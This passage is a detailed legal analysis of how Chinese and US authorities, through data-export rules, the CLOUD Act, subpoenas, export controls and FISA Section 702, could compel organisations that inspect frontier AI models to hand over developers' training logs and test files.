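If the flaw is in software that the Chinese developer sells, however, the developer must report it to the ministry within two days of hearing about it from the institute. The institute can't explain the flaw to the American developer, and even a bare verdict of "failed on security" might reveal that an unpatched flaw exists. Duan and Xie gave 100,000 yuan as the top fine for an organisation that mishandled a flaw, but Article 65 of the amended Cybersecurity Law now allows up to 1,000,000 yuan in serious cases, and regulators can close the organisation's website or revoke its licence.

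### A US court order for the Chinese developer's file

Suppose an American company sues the Chinese developer in California for copying its technology, and asks the court for the institute's file, which is on a server in Beijing. The institute has opened a small office in San Francisco, so the court has authority over it, and the judge orders the institute to produce the file.

Article 36 forbids the institute to comply without approval. It can apply for approval, but the article sets no deadline for an answer and no test for granting one. The institute would be asking officials to let a Chinese company's secrets go to an American competitor. Approval under Article 36 might not be enough either, because other rules protect particular parts of the file:

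- **The test results** may be important data, which would need clearance under the export rules.
- **The training logs** may name employees, which brings in Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law. They may also describe training methods that fall under export controls.
- **The security findings** may describe unpatched flaws, which the institute can't give to overseas organisations other than the product's provider.

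A regulation that took effect on 13 April 2026 could add another ban. It lets China's justice ministry declare a foreign measure an improper use of jurisdiction abroad (full text translated in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”*, 2026). Nobody may then carry out the measure or help to do so without an exemption. Officials can inspect an organisation they suspect of complying with the measure, and a Chinese company harmed by the compliance can sue for its losses. Specific laws on data security and judicial assistance take priority, so Article 36 would normally govern the court order first. On 2 May 2026 the commerce ministry issued its first blocking order under older rules that grant similar powers, according to Zheng, Ying and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Han Kun. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial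 jurisdiction* (2026) identifies US sanctions as the order's target.

If the institute sends the file to California anyway, it risks a fine of up to 5,000,000 yuan (about $735,000) and the loss of its licence, and the staff responsible risk fines of up to 500,000 yuan each. If it keeps the file in Beijing, it disobeys the American judge, who may take the Chinese ban into account but can still punish the refusal. The institute can ask the judge to wait for Chinese approval, but if approval never comes, it will still have to choose.

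Keeping a second copy in San Francisco would not solve the problem. Article 36 applies only to data stored on the mainland, so it wouldn't cover that copy, but the institute would have to satisfy the export rules before sending it there. American authorities could also seize the copy much more easily.

Article 36 applies to whatever the institute stores in Beijing, including the American developer's file. If the developer sued the institute in California over a suspected leak of its secrets, the institute would need Chinese approval before giving the court that file.

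## What can US authorities obtain through the CLOUD Act and ordinary legal orders?

American authorities can reach the US nonprofit as easily as Chinese agencies can reach the Beijing institute, because the nonprofit's offices, its staff and the Chinese developer's file are all in the United States. But they have to use a specific legal instrument, and most of these involve a judge at some point. For an attestor, the ordinary subpoena is probably more important than the CLOUD Act of 2018 (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data), which foreign warnings usually cite.

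The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and a Chinese developer's training logs may show which chips it used. If federal prosecutors suspected that the developer had trained a model on smuggled chips, and learned that the nonprofit had its logs, they could plausibly demand them.

### From Microsoft's Irish server to the CLOUD Act

The CLOUD Act amended the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which governs companies that carry or store other people's messages and files. The 1986 Act restricts what these companies may disclose voluntarily and sets out what the government must do to compel disclosure. Investigators can get a customer's name, address and payment details with a subpoena. For other account records, such as a list of who wrote to whom, they need a court order based on "specific and articulable facts" showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation.

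US authorities need a search warrant to obtain the contents of messages and files. The text of the Act would allow a subpoena for some older content, but in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for email, and the Justice Department has generally followed that decision. To get a warrant, prosecutors must describe what they want and persuade a judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a specific crime in the account. In the chip case, they could probably get one if shipping records or a witness pointed to the developer. An official could not get one merely to learn how the developer trains its models.

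The 1986 Act did not mention data stored abroad. In December 2013 a federal magistrate in New York issued a warrant to Microsoft for an email account in a drug-trafficking investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. It argued that the Act did not apply outside the country. Prosecutors replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from the United States. Two lower-court judges agreed with the prosecutors, but an appeals court sided with Microsoft in July 2016. It reasoned that the Act exists to protect privacy, and that the invasion of privacy would happen in Dublin.

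The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018. Congress made the case moot the following month by passing the CLOUD Act. Section 2713 of Title 18, which the Act added, requires a provider to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Prosecutors still need a warrant for content.

### Is an attestor a "provider"?

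Section 2713 applies to providers of two kinds of service. An "electronic communication service", such as Gmail, gives users "the ability to send or receive wire or electronic communications". A "remote computing service", such as cloud storage, provides the public with "computer storage or processing services" through an electronic communications system.

The US nonprofit fits neither definition well. It offers no storage to the public. The Act's rules on remote computing cover content that a provider holds solely to store or process it for a customer, but the nonprofit takes in developers' files to read and judge them. Courts have also been reluctant to treat ordinary businesses as providers. In 2005 a federal court in New York held that the airline JetBlue did not become a communication service by taking bookings through its website. In *Andersen Consulting v. UOP* (1998), a court in Illinois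 found that a company did not serve "the public" by giving email accounts to its outside consultants.

A nonprofit attestor would come closer to being an electronic communication service if it built its own portal where developers upload files and exchange messages with inspectors. The legal definition doesn't require a service to be open to the public, so prosecutors could argue that the portal qualifies. They would gain little by winning, because they can subpoena the attestor anyway.

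The Act matters more for the nonprofit's suppliers. Google and Slack are providers, so if the nonprofit relies on them as METR does, prosecutors in the chip case could serve a warrant on Google for the training logs and another on Slack for the inspectors' discussion of those logs. If the warrants came with gag orders, the nonprofit might not find out. An American storage company would also have to produce the Swiss foundation's files stored in Zurich if the company controlled them.

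Justice Department guidance from December 2017 advises prosecutors to ask a business directly for its cloud data where this is practical and won't compromise the investigation. The nonprofit could then object, and perhaps warn the developer. But the guidance isn't binding law, and prosecutors who expected the nonprofit to warn the developer would have a good reason to get the data from Google instead.

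The CLOUD Act gave providers a new way to object. Within 14 days, a provider can ask the court to quash or modify the demand if it reasonably believes that its customer is neither a US person nor resident in the United States, and that disclosure would risk breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". Only a government that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States can qualify. Britain and Australia have such agreements, but China does not. The motion would fail for the US nonprofit anyway, because the nonprofit is an American customer no matter whose secrets it stores. The Act still lets courts weigh foreign law under older rules when the new motion is unavailable, but Google would have little reason to fight hard for a Chinese company that isn't its customer.

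### Subpoenas, searches and lawsuits

Prosecutors in the chip case would probably start with a grand jury subpoena. A grand jury is a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring charges, and prosecutors can issue subpoenas in its name without a judge's approval or probable cause. Under *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), a recipient who objects that the material is irrelevant must show "no reasonable possibility" that it will help the investigation. The nonprofit would struggle to show this for training logs, because the case concerns chips used for training. Its confidentiality agreement with the developer would not be a defence.

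A subpoena covers any records the recipient controls, including those held abroad. In the early 1980s Marc Rich & Co., a Swiss commodities trader, refused to give its records in Switzerland to an American grand jury conducting a tax investigation. In 1983 an appeals court upheld a contempt fine of $50,000 a day. In 1984 another appeals court upheld a fine of $1,825,000 on the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank that had delayed producing records from its Caribbean branches, arguing that local secrecy law forbade their disclosure.

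If prosecutors feared that the nonprofit would delete the logs, they could ask a judge for a search warrant and seize its computers, even if they didn't suspect it of anything. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed police to search a student newspaper for photographs of a crime that other people had committed. Congress responded in 1980 with the Privacy Protection Act, which usually requires officers to use a subpoena when the material belongs to someone preparing to publish. An evaluator like METR might be able to invoke that law because it publishes long reports, but an attestor that only issues verdicts would have a weaker claim.

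Private companies can demand the file too. Suppose again that an American company sues the Chinese developer in California for copying its technology. Courts have generally read the Stored Communications Act as barring providers from giving message content to civil litigants, so the company can't get the logs from Google. But it can subpoena the nonprofit, which then has to retrieve the files from its Google account. The nonprofit can object that the file contains trade secrets. The company would then have to show a substantial need for it, and the judge could let only the company's outside lawyers and experts see it. Such limits are routine, and they probably protect the Chinese developer better against its competitor than against the government.

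Section 1782 of Title 28 lets a federal judge order a person in the United States to produce evidence for use in a foreign court, so a Chinese company involved in a lawsuit in China could also ask an American court for the American developer's file. The statute doesn't exclude China, though the judge may refuse or impose conditions, and would probably be wary of sending an AI developer's secrets to a Chinese court.

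### When Chinese law forbids disclosure

Unlike the US nonprofit, the Beijing institute with a San Francisco office would break Chinese law by obeying a US court order. US courts handle such conflicts through comity, which means they weigh the foreign state's laws and interests before enforcing the order.

In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that American courts can order the production of documents even when a foreign blocking rule forbids it. It listed five factors for judges to consider: how important the documents are, how specific the request is, whether the documents originated in the United States, whether they can be obtained another way, and which country's interests would suffer more.

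The most relevant decision for an attestor is *In re Sealed Case*, which the federal appeals court in Washington issued in July 2019. Prosecutors suspected a defunct Hong Kong company of moving money for North Korea's nuclear weapons programme in breach of US sanctions, and in December 2017 they demanded its account records from three Chinese banks. Two had branches in the United States and received grand jury subpoenas. The third had no US branch, only accounts at American banks through which it cleared dollar payments. It received a subpoena under the Patriot Act, which lets the government demand that foreign banks with such accounts hand over records related to them.

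The banks replied that Chinese law barred them from sending the records directly, and that the Americans should ask China's justice ministry under the two countries' legal assistance agreement. The ministry supported the banks. The trial judge ordered them to comply in March 2019, held them in contempt in April, and set a fine of $50,000 a day for each, suspended while they appealed.

The appeals court upheld all three contempt orders. It found that the two banks with American branches had accepted American jurisdiction when they applied to open them, and that the third bank's dollar accounts were a sufficient connection to the United States. In weighing comity, the court counted the records' location in China in the banks' favour. But the records were important, the request was specific, and past requests under the legal assistance agreement had a poor history of producing results. The court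 also gave great weight to the American interest in stopping North Korea's weapons programme, and found that China's interest in controlling how its banks release records did not outweigh it.

Prosecutors in the chip case could make most of the same points against the Beijing institute. The logs would be central evidence, the request could be narrow, and China would be unlikely to volunteer proof that one of its leading AI companies had used smuggled chips. The institute's best argument might be that chip smuggling is less serious than nuclear proliferation, but a US government that treats advanced AI as a matter of national security would dispute that.

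Courts have been less consistent in civil cases. In the counterfeiting case *Tiffany v. Andrew* (2011), a federal court in New York told the jeweller to seek Chinese bank records through an international evidence convention first. But in a software piracy case brought by the American company Cadence, a judge in northern California in 2022 ordered the Beijing affiliate of the engineering firm Syntronic to send computers to the United States for inspection. The judge rejected the argument that China's Personal Information Protection Law barred the transfer.

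The fine of $50,000 a day was small for a large bank, but it adds up to more than $18 million a year, which few nonprofits could pay. At that rate, an American fine on the institute would exceed the most it could be fined under China's Data Security Law on the fifteenth day. However, a US judge would normally adjust the fine to the institute's means, and China could also revoke its licence. If the institute had no American office, staff or accounts, a US court probably couldn't fine it at all. The Patriot Act power used against the third bank applies only to banks.

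### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry towards military needs, lets the president demand information without a legal case, which prosecutors and private litigants need. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information from "any person", inspect premises and take sworn testimony when necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the Act. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no government agency already has adequate data.

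In October 2023 the Biden administration issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers of the most powerful AI models. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports from anyone planning a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have had to describe their training, the security around their model weights and the results of their safety tests, much the same information an attestor would see. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finalised the rule.

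An attestor trains no models, so the proposed rule would not have covered it. But Section 705 applies to any person, so a future rule could cover evaluators. Officials could fairly easily connect an American developer's file with the capacity of American industry. A demand for the Chinese developer's file would be harder to justify, though they might argue that they need to compare American industry with its main competitor.

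Section 705 bars officials from publishing or disclosing information if the person who supplies it asks for confidential treatment, unless the president finds that withholding it would be "contrary to the interest of the national defense". An official who wilfully breaks this rule can go to prison for a year. The attestor would have to make the request, since it would be supplying the information. The rule would probably keep the file away from competitors, although the president decides when the exception applies. The government would already have the information that the developer wanted to keep from it.

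The Defense Production Act (DPA) may soon lapse. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported in September that the Act is set to expire in December 2026. President Trump had cited it as an existing power that could rein in AI threats, while experts warned that nobody had tested it on the most advanced models. A bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would extend the Act by five years. Congress has let it lapse before, most recently in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

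A lapse in the Defense Production Act might not end the president's power to demand information, because Section 705 grants that power while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four provisions that never expire, and Section 705 is not one of them. An attestor that received a demand during a lapse could therefore argue that the section had expired with the rest of the Act, though it would risk prosecution. The U.S. Code's *Data collection authority of President* contains a nearly identical power in the laws governing the armed forces. That power can be used to carry out certain chapters on the defence industry, and it does not depend on renewal of the Defense Production Act.

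### The order to cut off Fable 5

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the Commerce Department sent the company a letter on 12 June 2026 ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its newest models. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

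The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before Anthropic exported the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes this passage and adds that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The legal basis was export control law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two grounds in the letter:

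- **Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50**, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations**, which allows BIS to tell a particular person that they need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries.

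Lawyers questioned whether these provisions supported such a broad order. The second ground concerns a short list of countries, but the order covered foreigners from everywhere. Mayer Brown also notes that BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that someone who sends a prompt and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has released them. The House had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the consultation process the statute requires for new controls (Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*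 (2026)).

An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that such letters need no formal approval from other departments, and that BIS still had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

The order was weakest in its treatment of remote access, but an attestor that held weights or training methods could not rely on that weakness. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also send its letters to organisations other than developers. Its regulation, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, lets it notify "you", meaning anyone who might export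 a covered item, and tells officials to refuse licences by default.

If the US nonprofit received such a letter, it could need a licence before it showed the American developer's training methods to a foreign colleague. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, though it generally exempts permanent residents. The treaty body, with its joint American and Chinese staff, might have to stop inspecting American developers. An attestor would need an exception like the one the government made on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that the government allowed a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5.

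The order stopped Anthropic from sharing its models with foreigners, but did not compel it to disclose anything to the government. When the controls ended, however, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promised officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of serious ways around those safeguards. Anthropic presents these commitments as an extension of earlier voluntary work, and it had cooperated with federal testers for nearly two years. But a company has an obvious incentive to offer more access when the government has just switched off its main products. Donald Clarke's point that Chinese officials have many kinds of pressure besides prosecution applies to some extent in the United States too.

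American companies can fight such pressure in court, with mixed results. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes in February 2026, after a dispute over military uses of the company's models. A federal judge in California struck down one designation in August, and the appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

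Export control law does contain a power to compel disclosure, separate from the one Lutnick used. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section lets the commerce secretary subpoena records and testimony from "any person" to enforce export controls. In the chip case, BIS could use this power to demand the Chinese developer's training logs from the US nonprofit without probable cause or a grand jury. If the nonprofit refused, the department would have to ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena, and the nonprofit would get a hearing before the court could punish it for contempt. The nonprofit would find it much harder to contest a licence requirement like Anthropic's, because the statute exempts most export control decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies.

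BIS may not make public the information it collects unless the secretary decides that doing so is in the national interest. But the chair or senior minority member of the relevant congressional committee can ask to see it, and the department may share it case by case with agencies that have no role in enforcing export controls. An American intelligence agency could therefore receive the Chinese developer's training logs from BIS even if it could never have obtained a warrant for them.

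## What did FISA Section 702 reach, and what remains since it lapsed?

Prosecutors must suspect a crime before they can demand the Chinese developer's file, but American intelligence agencies have powers they can use without suspecting one. The best known is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008 to let the agencies collect foreigners' communications with the help of American companies. It lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the agencies can keep collecting under it until March 2027.

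### How the agencies choose a target

Under the original FISA of 1978, the government applies to a special court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, for an order against each target and must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Section 702 removed that step for foreigners abroad. The court approves the programme's rules for up to a year at a time, and the government doesn't seek its approval for individual targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

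Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit a certification to the court, with procedures for choosing targets, limiting the collection and use of Americans' information, and searching what the agencies have collected. The court approves the certification if it finds that these procedures comply with the statute and the Constitution. The government can then send directives to electronic communication service providers, ordering them to assist in secret. Analysts pick the targets and identify them by details such as an email address or phone number. US intelligence officials estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

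The agencies may not target anyone in the United States, or a "US person" anywhere. That term covers citizens, permanent residents and most organisations formed in the country, so it includes the US nonprofit and the American developer. They also may not target a foreigner as a pretext for watching a particular person in the United States.

None of this protects an engineer who works for the Chinese developer in Hangzhou. The government only has to expect to obtain foreign intelligence; it doesn't have to suspect the engineer of anything. FISA's definition of foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign power or territory that relates to American national defence or foreign affairs. Training logs showing how far a leading Chinese developer had progressed, and whose chips it had used, would plausibly qualify.

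The subject must also fall within a certification. Officials have described earlier certifications as covering foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, and weapons proliferation. A developer that works for the Chinese military would fit the first category fairly easily, but a purely commercial developer would be a harder case. The court's March 2026 order is still secret, so developers can't find out whether AI now has its own category.

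### What the agencies would collect from an inspection

If the engineer emails training logs to the nonprofit from an account with an American provider, and analysts have selected that account, they would get the message, the attached logs and the inspector's reply. The agencies can lawfully collect the reply, even though the inspector is a US person, because the engineer is the target.

They could probably also get whatever the engineer stores in the account. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* notes that Apple lists photos, email and device backups among the content a surveillance court order can require. If the engineer used a Chinese email service instead, the agencies might have to intercept the message as it crossed an American carrier's network, where encryption could prevent them from reading it.

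Most of the nonprofit's own files would stay out of reach. Neither an inspector's notes nor a draft verdict that inspectors pass around the office is a communication with the engineer. The statute bars the agencies from intentionally collecting messages that merely mention a target, or messages whose sender and recipients are all known to be in the United States. If inspectors read the logs on the developer's premises and carry nothing away, there is no message to collect.

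The Swiss foundation has much less protection. It is a foreign organisation outside the United States, so the agencies can target its staff and order the American storage company to help. They can collect everything in a selected account, including the American developer's training logs, provided they aren't using the foundation as a pretext for watching a particular person in the United States. A developer that chooses a Geneva attestor for its neutrality might find its files more exposed under Section 702 than they would be with a Delaware nonprofit.

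Agencies can later search what they have collected. In 2024, Congress wrote into law approval procedures for FBI searches for Americans' communications. The FBI counted 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. The procedures would cover a search for the American developer's name but not one for the Chinese developer's name, and the warrant requirement that privacy groups want Congress to add would not change that.

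### Who counts as a provider?

The nonprofit would be in a more awkward position if the government could send it a directive directly. It might then have to help the government collect whatever the Chinese engineers sent the nonprofit, without telling the developer.

The definition of a provider in the U.S. Code's *§ 1881. Definitions* covers telephone companies, the email and cloud storage services that the CLOUD Act covers, and any other "communication service provider" with access to communications as they are sent or stored. Peter Swire, an American privacy scholar, thought this was already very broad. In testimony published by the law firm Alston & Bird, he argued that a ruling against Section 702 would affect almost any company operating in both the European Union and the United States, because a company that gives its staff email arguably provides a communication service. By that reasoning,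 the nonprofit would have been a provider all along.

The surveillance courts read the definition more narrowly. In 2022 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ruled that a company whose name remains secret fell outside it, and its appeals court agreed in 2023. ZwillGen, an American law firm, reads the rulings as excluding companies that merely have access to the equipment that carries or stores communications. The New York Times reported in April 2024 that the dispute concerned a data centre for cloud computing.

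Congress responded that month with the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which extended the definition to "any other service provider" with access to equipment that is, or may be, used to send or store communications. The service itself no longer has to be a communication service. The Act also added "custodian" to the definition, which already covered people such as a provider's employees and agents.

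The new category exempts places that serve primarily as hotels or similar lodgings, homes, community facilities such as schools and hospitals, or restaurants, but it has no exemption for offices.

Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that campaigns for limits on surveillance, warned in the Daily Dot that an earlier House version of the change "vastly expands the universe of U.S. businesses that can be conscripted". The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024), published in the Congressional Record, calls the enacted change a "technical modification".

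The Justice Department also assured senators that it would use the new category only for the type of provider in the court case. That would make the change small, but the type of provider is classified, as the campaign group Restore the Fourth complains in *Scope of FISA Sec 702 ECSP Provision Narrowed but Remains Classified*. A later administration could drop the assurance without changing the law. A Chinese developer could reasonably give the assurance as little weight as the FCC gave Huawei's reading of Chinese law, although an American provider can at least ask a court to review a directive.

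**The nonprofit** probably fits the 2024 text, because it provides a service and has access to laptops and routers that store and send communications. If the Justice Department keeps its assurance, it probably won't apply this category to the nonprofit, since inspecting AI models is nothing like running a data centre. But an upload portal could make the nonprofit a provider under the older part of the definition, which the assurance doesn't cover.

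**Its landlord** might be a provider too. The owner of an office building may hold the keys to the room where the internet cables come in, and no exemption covers offices. If a tenant is itself a provider, the government could also argue that the landlord is a "custodian" under the statute. ZwillGen, commenting on an earlier bill that used the same word, thought it could cover companies that supply a provider with equipment, storage or even cleaning. The landlord could then have to let technicians into the cable room without telling the nonprofit. The government could still lawfully collect only a foreign target's communications, so it could get the engineer's emails to the nonprofit but not the inspectors' internal discussion.

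An attestor's American cloud host, such as Google, counted as a provider under Section 702 even before the 2024 change to the definition. The host would have to help the government surveil a targeted engineer under either version, so the dispute over the change matters little to an attestor that keeps its correspondence there.

### The lapse, and collection until March 2027

Congress failed to extend Section 702 before it expired on 12 June. The expiry automatically repealed all of Title VII of FISA, which contains Section 702. According to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026), Democrats opposed an extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official whom critics regarded as a Trump loyalist, to oversee the intelligence agencies.

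Collection didn't stop, because under a transition rule Congress had written, any "order, authorization, or directive" issued under Title VII continues until its own expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Lawmakers and congressional aides have said that the court gave its latest one-year approval in March 2026. The order is unpublished, but Sledge says collection under it must end on 17 March 2027 (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). The Brennan Center calculated the same date.

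Until then, a provider that has a directive must obey it. The surveillance court can still enforce directives, and the law still protects companies from being sued for complying. A company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day, according to Michigan Public (2026), five times the fine that American courts imposed on each of the three Chinese banks. The lapse would be a poor ground for challenging a directive, since in 2008 the surveillance court held that directives issued under an earlier, temporary law remained enforceable after that law expired.

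An attestor that had no directive on 12 June might have a better argument. The transition rule preserves directives already in effect, but it is less clear that the government can issue one to a new recipient. The government would presumably reply that the yearly authorisation is also still in effect, and that the power to issue directives comes with it. The attestor's argument would not protect its correspondence if its cloud host already had a directive. The agencies could probably select a new engineer's account under that directive, because Title VII's rules continue to apply to it.

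The administration wants Section 702 back. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that the Republican senator Mike Rounds plans to attach a renewal to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wants to act before the new Congress meets in January, and expects "a very different 702" if the decision waits until then. Sledge reports that Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms. *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (Demand Progress, 2026) announced a letter in which that group and 26 others oppose using the defence bill to renew Section 702.

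Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, published on 4 December, reports no later decision.

The definition of a provider matters more to an attestor than searches for Americans' communications, the subject of most of the argument in Congress. One House bill, H.R. 8035, would extend Section 702 unchanged, including the 2024 additions. A Senate bill, S. 3893, would narrow the definition, and it includes an end date for the 2024 changes and a limit on directives to certain providers.

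### What the agencies could still do after a full lapse

If Congress does nothing, the agencies will have to go back to individual FISA orders for most surveillance inside the United States. The government must describe the target and swear to the facts behind its belief that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. A judge then decides whether there is probable cause, after hearing only from the government. In an emergency, the attorney general can start the surveillance first and apply to the court within seven days.

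This is a real obstacle when the target is an ordinary engineer in Hangzhou. The government would have to show, for example, that the Chinese government directs and controls the developer, or that the engineer works for Chinese intelligence. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to help if asked, but that duty doesn't prove that officials run the company. A judge who accepted it as proof would be treating every organisation in China as a foreign power. Evidence of military contracts or of Communist Party control over the developer's decisions would be more persuasive.

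Once the government has an order, it can enlist more people than it clearly could under Section 702. The U.S. Code expressly allows surveillance court orders to require help from a "landlord, custodian, or other person," so the government would not have to argue that the nonprofit's landlord was a communications business. The order can also cover any facility the target uses or is about to use, which could include the nonprofit's upload portal.

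A separate part of FISA allows secret physical searches, which are a greater threat to an attestor's files. The government again needs probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It must also show that the place or property to be searched contains foreign intelligence, and that the target owns, uses or possesses that place or property, or is sending or receiving it. The nonprofit doesn't have to be the target. If the Chinese developer counted as a foreign power and still owned the logs it had lent to the nonprofit, the government could argue that this ownership allowed it to search the nonprofit's office for them. Agents could copy the logs, and FISA doesn't generally require them to tell the nonprofit afterwards, whereas police who carry out an ordinary search warrant normally leave a copy of the warrant.

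Section 1802 of Title 50 lets the attorney general authorise surveillance for up to a year without a court order. The surveillance must be directed only at channels that foreign powers alone use, or at technical signals from property that a foreign power openly and exclusively controls, and there must be no substantial likelihood of picking up a US person's communications. This would cover an embassy's private link to its capital, but not correspondence with the US nonprofit, because the nonprofit is a US person.

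The FBI can also issue national security letters without going to a judge, and it can attach a gag order to them. One type requires communication companies to provide a customer's name, address, length of service and call billing records if the FBI certifies that they are relevant to a national security investigation. Other types cover financial and credit records. The FBI can't use the letters to demand the content of a message or a training log, but the records could show when the nonprofit's inspectors phoned the Chinese developer and who paid for the inspection.

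Until it lapsed in March 2020, Section 215 of the Patriot Act gave the US government a broader power under FISA to obtain business records, which would have covered an attestor's files. The version that remains covers only transport carriers, hotels and similar lodgings, storage facilities and vehicle rental companies. It might still matter to an attestor that keeps paper files in a commercial warehouse.

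Outside the United States, the agencies rely mainly on Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, which governs intelligence work that FISA doesn't cover. They can intercept foreign communications or break into foreign networks without a surveillance court's approval. The order doesn't let them force a company to hand anything over, so this kind of collection is closer to theft than to compelled disclosure. The agencies could collect data this way from the Swiss foundation's laptops and the Beijing institute's servers, and neither organisation would receive a demand it could contest.

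The executive branch may try to do more with this kind of authority. Shortly before the lapse, the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap left by Title VII. Such an order could expand collection abroad, but overriding FISA's requirement for individual court orders at home would invite a serious constitutional challenge.

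### How much the lapse helps each attestor

The lapse gives the US nonprofit no added protection until March 2027, and little after that. A full lapse would make its correspondence with ordinary Chinese engineers harder to collect, which would help somewhat if the developer sends its most sensitive material by email. But Section 702 mostly didn't cover the nonprofit's stored files even before the lapse. Prosecutors could still get those files with a grand jury subpoena, and export officials with a subpoena of their own, as easily as before.

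The Swiss foundation would gain more from a full lapse, because Section 702 let the agencies target its staff and collect data from their American cloud accounts without an individual order. The agencies would then need a FISA order against a foreign power or its agent, and a neutral foundation should not qualify as either. Prosecutors could still use a warrant under the CLOUD Act if they had evidence of a crime, and the agencies could still try to hack the foundation from outside.

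The treaty body runs its own servers, so the lapse would mainly protect staff who use American email or messaging services. It would hardly matter for the Beijing institute, which keeps its files in China.

The lapse could leave American inspectors who travel to China slightly worse off. Title VII also required the agencies to get a court order before targeting a US person abroad, and that requirement lapsed with the rest. Executive Order 12333 still requires the attorney general to find probable cause that the inspector is an agent of a foreign power, but the attorney general belongs to the same administration as the agencies asking for permission.

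An attestor would be unwise to rely on the lapse when it promises confidentiality, because Congress may pass a new Section 702 while developers' secrets are still valuable. Himes and Wyden disagree about its terms, but both want some version of it.

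## Could an attestor refuse, contest or reveal a secret demand?

The US nonprofit could usually warn the Chinese developer about a grand jury subpoena. Rule 6(e) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure imposes secrecy on grand jurors, prosecutors and court staff, but not on a witness who receives a subpoena. If prosecutors in the chip case demanded the training logs this way, the nonprofit could tell the developer the same day, provided it wasn't helping anyone destroy evidence. It could also ask a judge to quash the subpoena before handing anything over.

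Prosecutors who want to prevent that phone call can send their demand to the nonprofit's cloud host instead. Intelligence agencies have their own kinds of demands, which include secrecy requirements.

### Silencing the cloud host

When prosecutors serve a warrant or subpoena on a communications or cloud company, Section 2705(b) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code lets them ask a court for a gag order. The judge must grant it if there is "reason to believe" that disclosing the demand would endanger someone, help a suspect flee, lead to the destruction of evidence or the intimidation of witnesses, or otherwise seriously jeopardise an investigation or unduly delay a trial. The section sets no maximum length for the order.

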